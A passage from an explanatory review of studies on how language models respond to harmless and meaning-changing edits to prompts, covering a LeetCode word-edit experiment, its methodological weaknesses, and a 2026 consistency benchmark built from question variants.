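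Qwen did much better on problems about putting objects in order, solving 96% of the originals. When an edit changed the answer, its accuracy stayed almost the same, and it gave the old answer only 3% of the time. Even a model with 4 billion parameters can evidently follow a changed rule on problems that it solves reliably. The largest model in the study has 27 billion parameters, so these flip rates are weak evidence of how the leading systems of 2026 would perform.

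### Program descriptions with deleted and changed words

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, compared harmless edits to programming exercises with edits that change the task. They took 50 problems from LeetCode, a website that provides tests for checking solutions, and edited each description in up to ten cumulative steps. Six models (GPT-4.1, o4-mini-high, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without its reasoning mode) wrote 11,853 programs, which the researchers ran against the original tests.

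The original function name often describes the task, so the researchers also tried a version with the neutral name "solved". The table shows the share of programs that still passed the original tests.

| Edit to the description | Original function name | Neutral name |
|---|---|---|
| Delete words | 85% | 65% |
| Replace ordinary words with obscure technical terms | 56% | 46% |
| Change a key word, such as "max" to "min" | 46% | 34% |

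The 85% figure is for descriptions that had lost 90% of their text, according to the paper's summary. The method section instead describes deleting a tenth of the *remaining* text at each step, which would leave about 35% after ten steps. Either way, the deletions barely lowered the models' success rate, since they failed 8% to 15% of the problems before any edit. This isn't clearly a fault, because when most of a description is missing but the function name identifies a well-known exercise, the original task is the best guess. The prompt also required a program, so the models had little opportunity to ask what the user wanted.

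Ismailov and Asanova conclude from the last row that only 54% of programs reacted to a changed word. The main objection is that they counted every program that failed the original tests as a reaction, whether or not it solved the new task. If "max" becomes "min", a correct program for the minimum fails the old tests, but so does a buggy program for the maximum. A model that ignored every edit would still appear to react in 8% to 15% of cases, because it couldn't solve those problems even before the edits. If those problems stay unsolved after the edits, the reaction rate on the others is about 46% to 50%. Nobody knows how many of the programs counted as reactions there solved the new task.

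The tests can also count correct answers as failures. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the replacement words, and Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge that some edited tasks may have the same solution as the original. One exercise asks for the number of segments in a text, where a segment is an unbroken sequence of non-space characters. When "characters" became "glyphs", the models still split the text at the spaces. The paper counts this as a failure to adapt, but the edit doesn't move the spaces, so the number of segments is the same.

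The 54% also averages over up to ten accumulated changes, so it isn't a rate for single edits. By the tenth step, for most standard models, fewer than 30% of programs passed the original tests.

The reasoning models were no more sensitive to the edits than the standard ones. Their pass rate on the original tests was 4 points higher after jargon edits and 1.6 points higher after word changes, though the second difference could be due to chance. The researchers ran them only with the neutral function name. This pass rate would rise if a model wrote better programs for the original task and fall if it responded better to the edited one, so it can't show whether reasoning helped. Grading each program against new tests for the edited task would show that.

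Familiar wording seems to trigger memorized solutions. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) examines 52 cases in which rewording a description turned a small Qwen model's wrong program into a correct one. In some cases, new variable names apparently stopped the model from reproducing a memorized wrong solution. A harmless edit can therefore improve an answer, and a test that counts only the answers that get worse would miss this.

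### Consistency at the end of 2026

The best models of late 2026 rarely fail on simple questions, but they are less reliable across several versions of a question. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, built 136 groups of four questions that people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture or following an instruction about the letters of a word. Each group has an original question and three variants with different names, order or visual details. The researchers asked every question six times and calculated how often a model would be right under increasingly strict conditions. These are the averages for the five best of 18 models:

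| Condition | Average |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96.9% |
| Right four times in a row on the same question | 95.5% |
| Right four times in a row on all four questions in a group | 85.8% |

Of the 11-point loss, repeating the same question accounts for 1.3 points and including the variants accounts for 9.7. The variants weren't noticeably harder than the originals, but as with contrast sets, a larger group gives a model more chances to fail. If errors were independent, about 83% of the groups (0.955⁴) would be fully correct, a slightly larger loss than the one measured.

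However, some versions of a question cause more failures than others even when the task stays the same, so the failures aren't purely random. In most groups where one of the 12 best models failed, it failed on only one of the four versions, and different models often failed on the same one. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version but rarely failed on the other three.

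*Humanity's First Exam* mixes variants that keep the correct answer with variants that change it, so it doesn't separate oversensitivity from undersensitivity. Its analysis of wrong answers comes closest to measuring undersensitivity. In 8% of them, the model accepted a false premise or answered a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the standard solution to a well-known riddle after an important condition had changed. These errors make up less than 1% of all answers, but most questions don't contain such a trap. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects, made up 73% of the wrong answers, so the overall score is also a poor measure of how models handle edited text. On questions without pictures, the nine best models passed 83% to 97% of the groups.

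The score of 85.8% doesn't mean that the models are less consistent than people, because nobody tested the same person on all the variants. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each original question once, and all four were right on only 63% of the questions. The questions are also harder than a random sample of easy ones, because the researchers kept only those that at least one of several earlier models had failed.

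Models improved quickly during 2026. GPT-5.5, which had the highest refusal score in *TrustDABench*, passed 51.7% of the groups in *Humanity's First Exam*, while GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92.4%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the progress, because GPT-5.5 was one of the models whose failures determined which questions to keep. Still, the table results come from models that are no longer the best available, and newer ones may do considerably better on the same edits.
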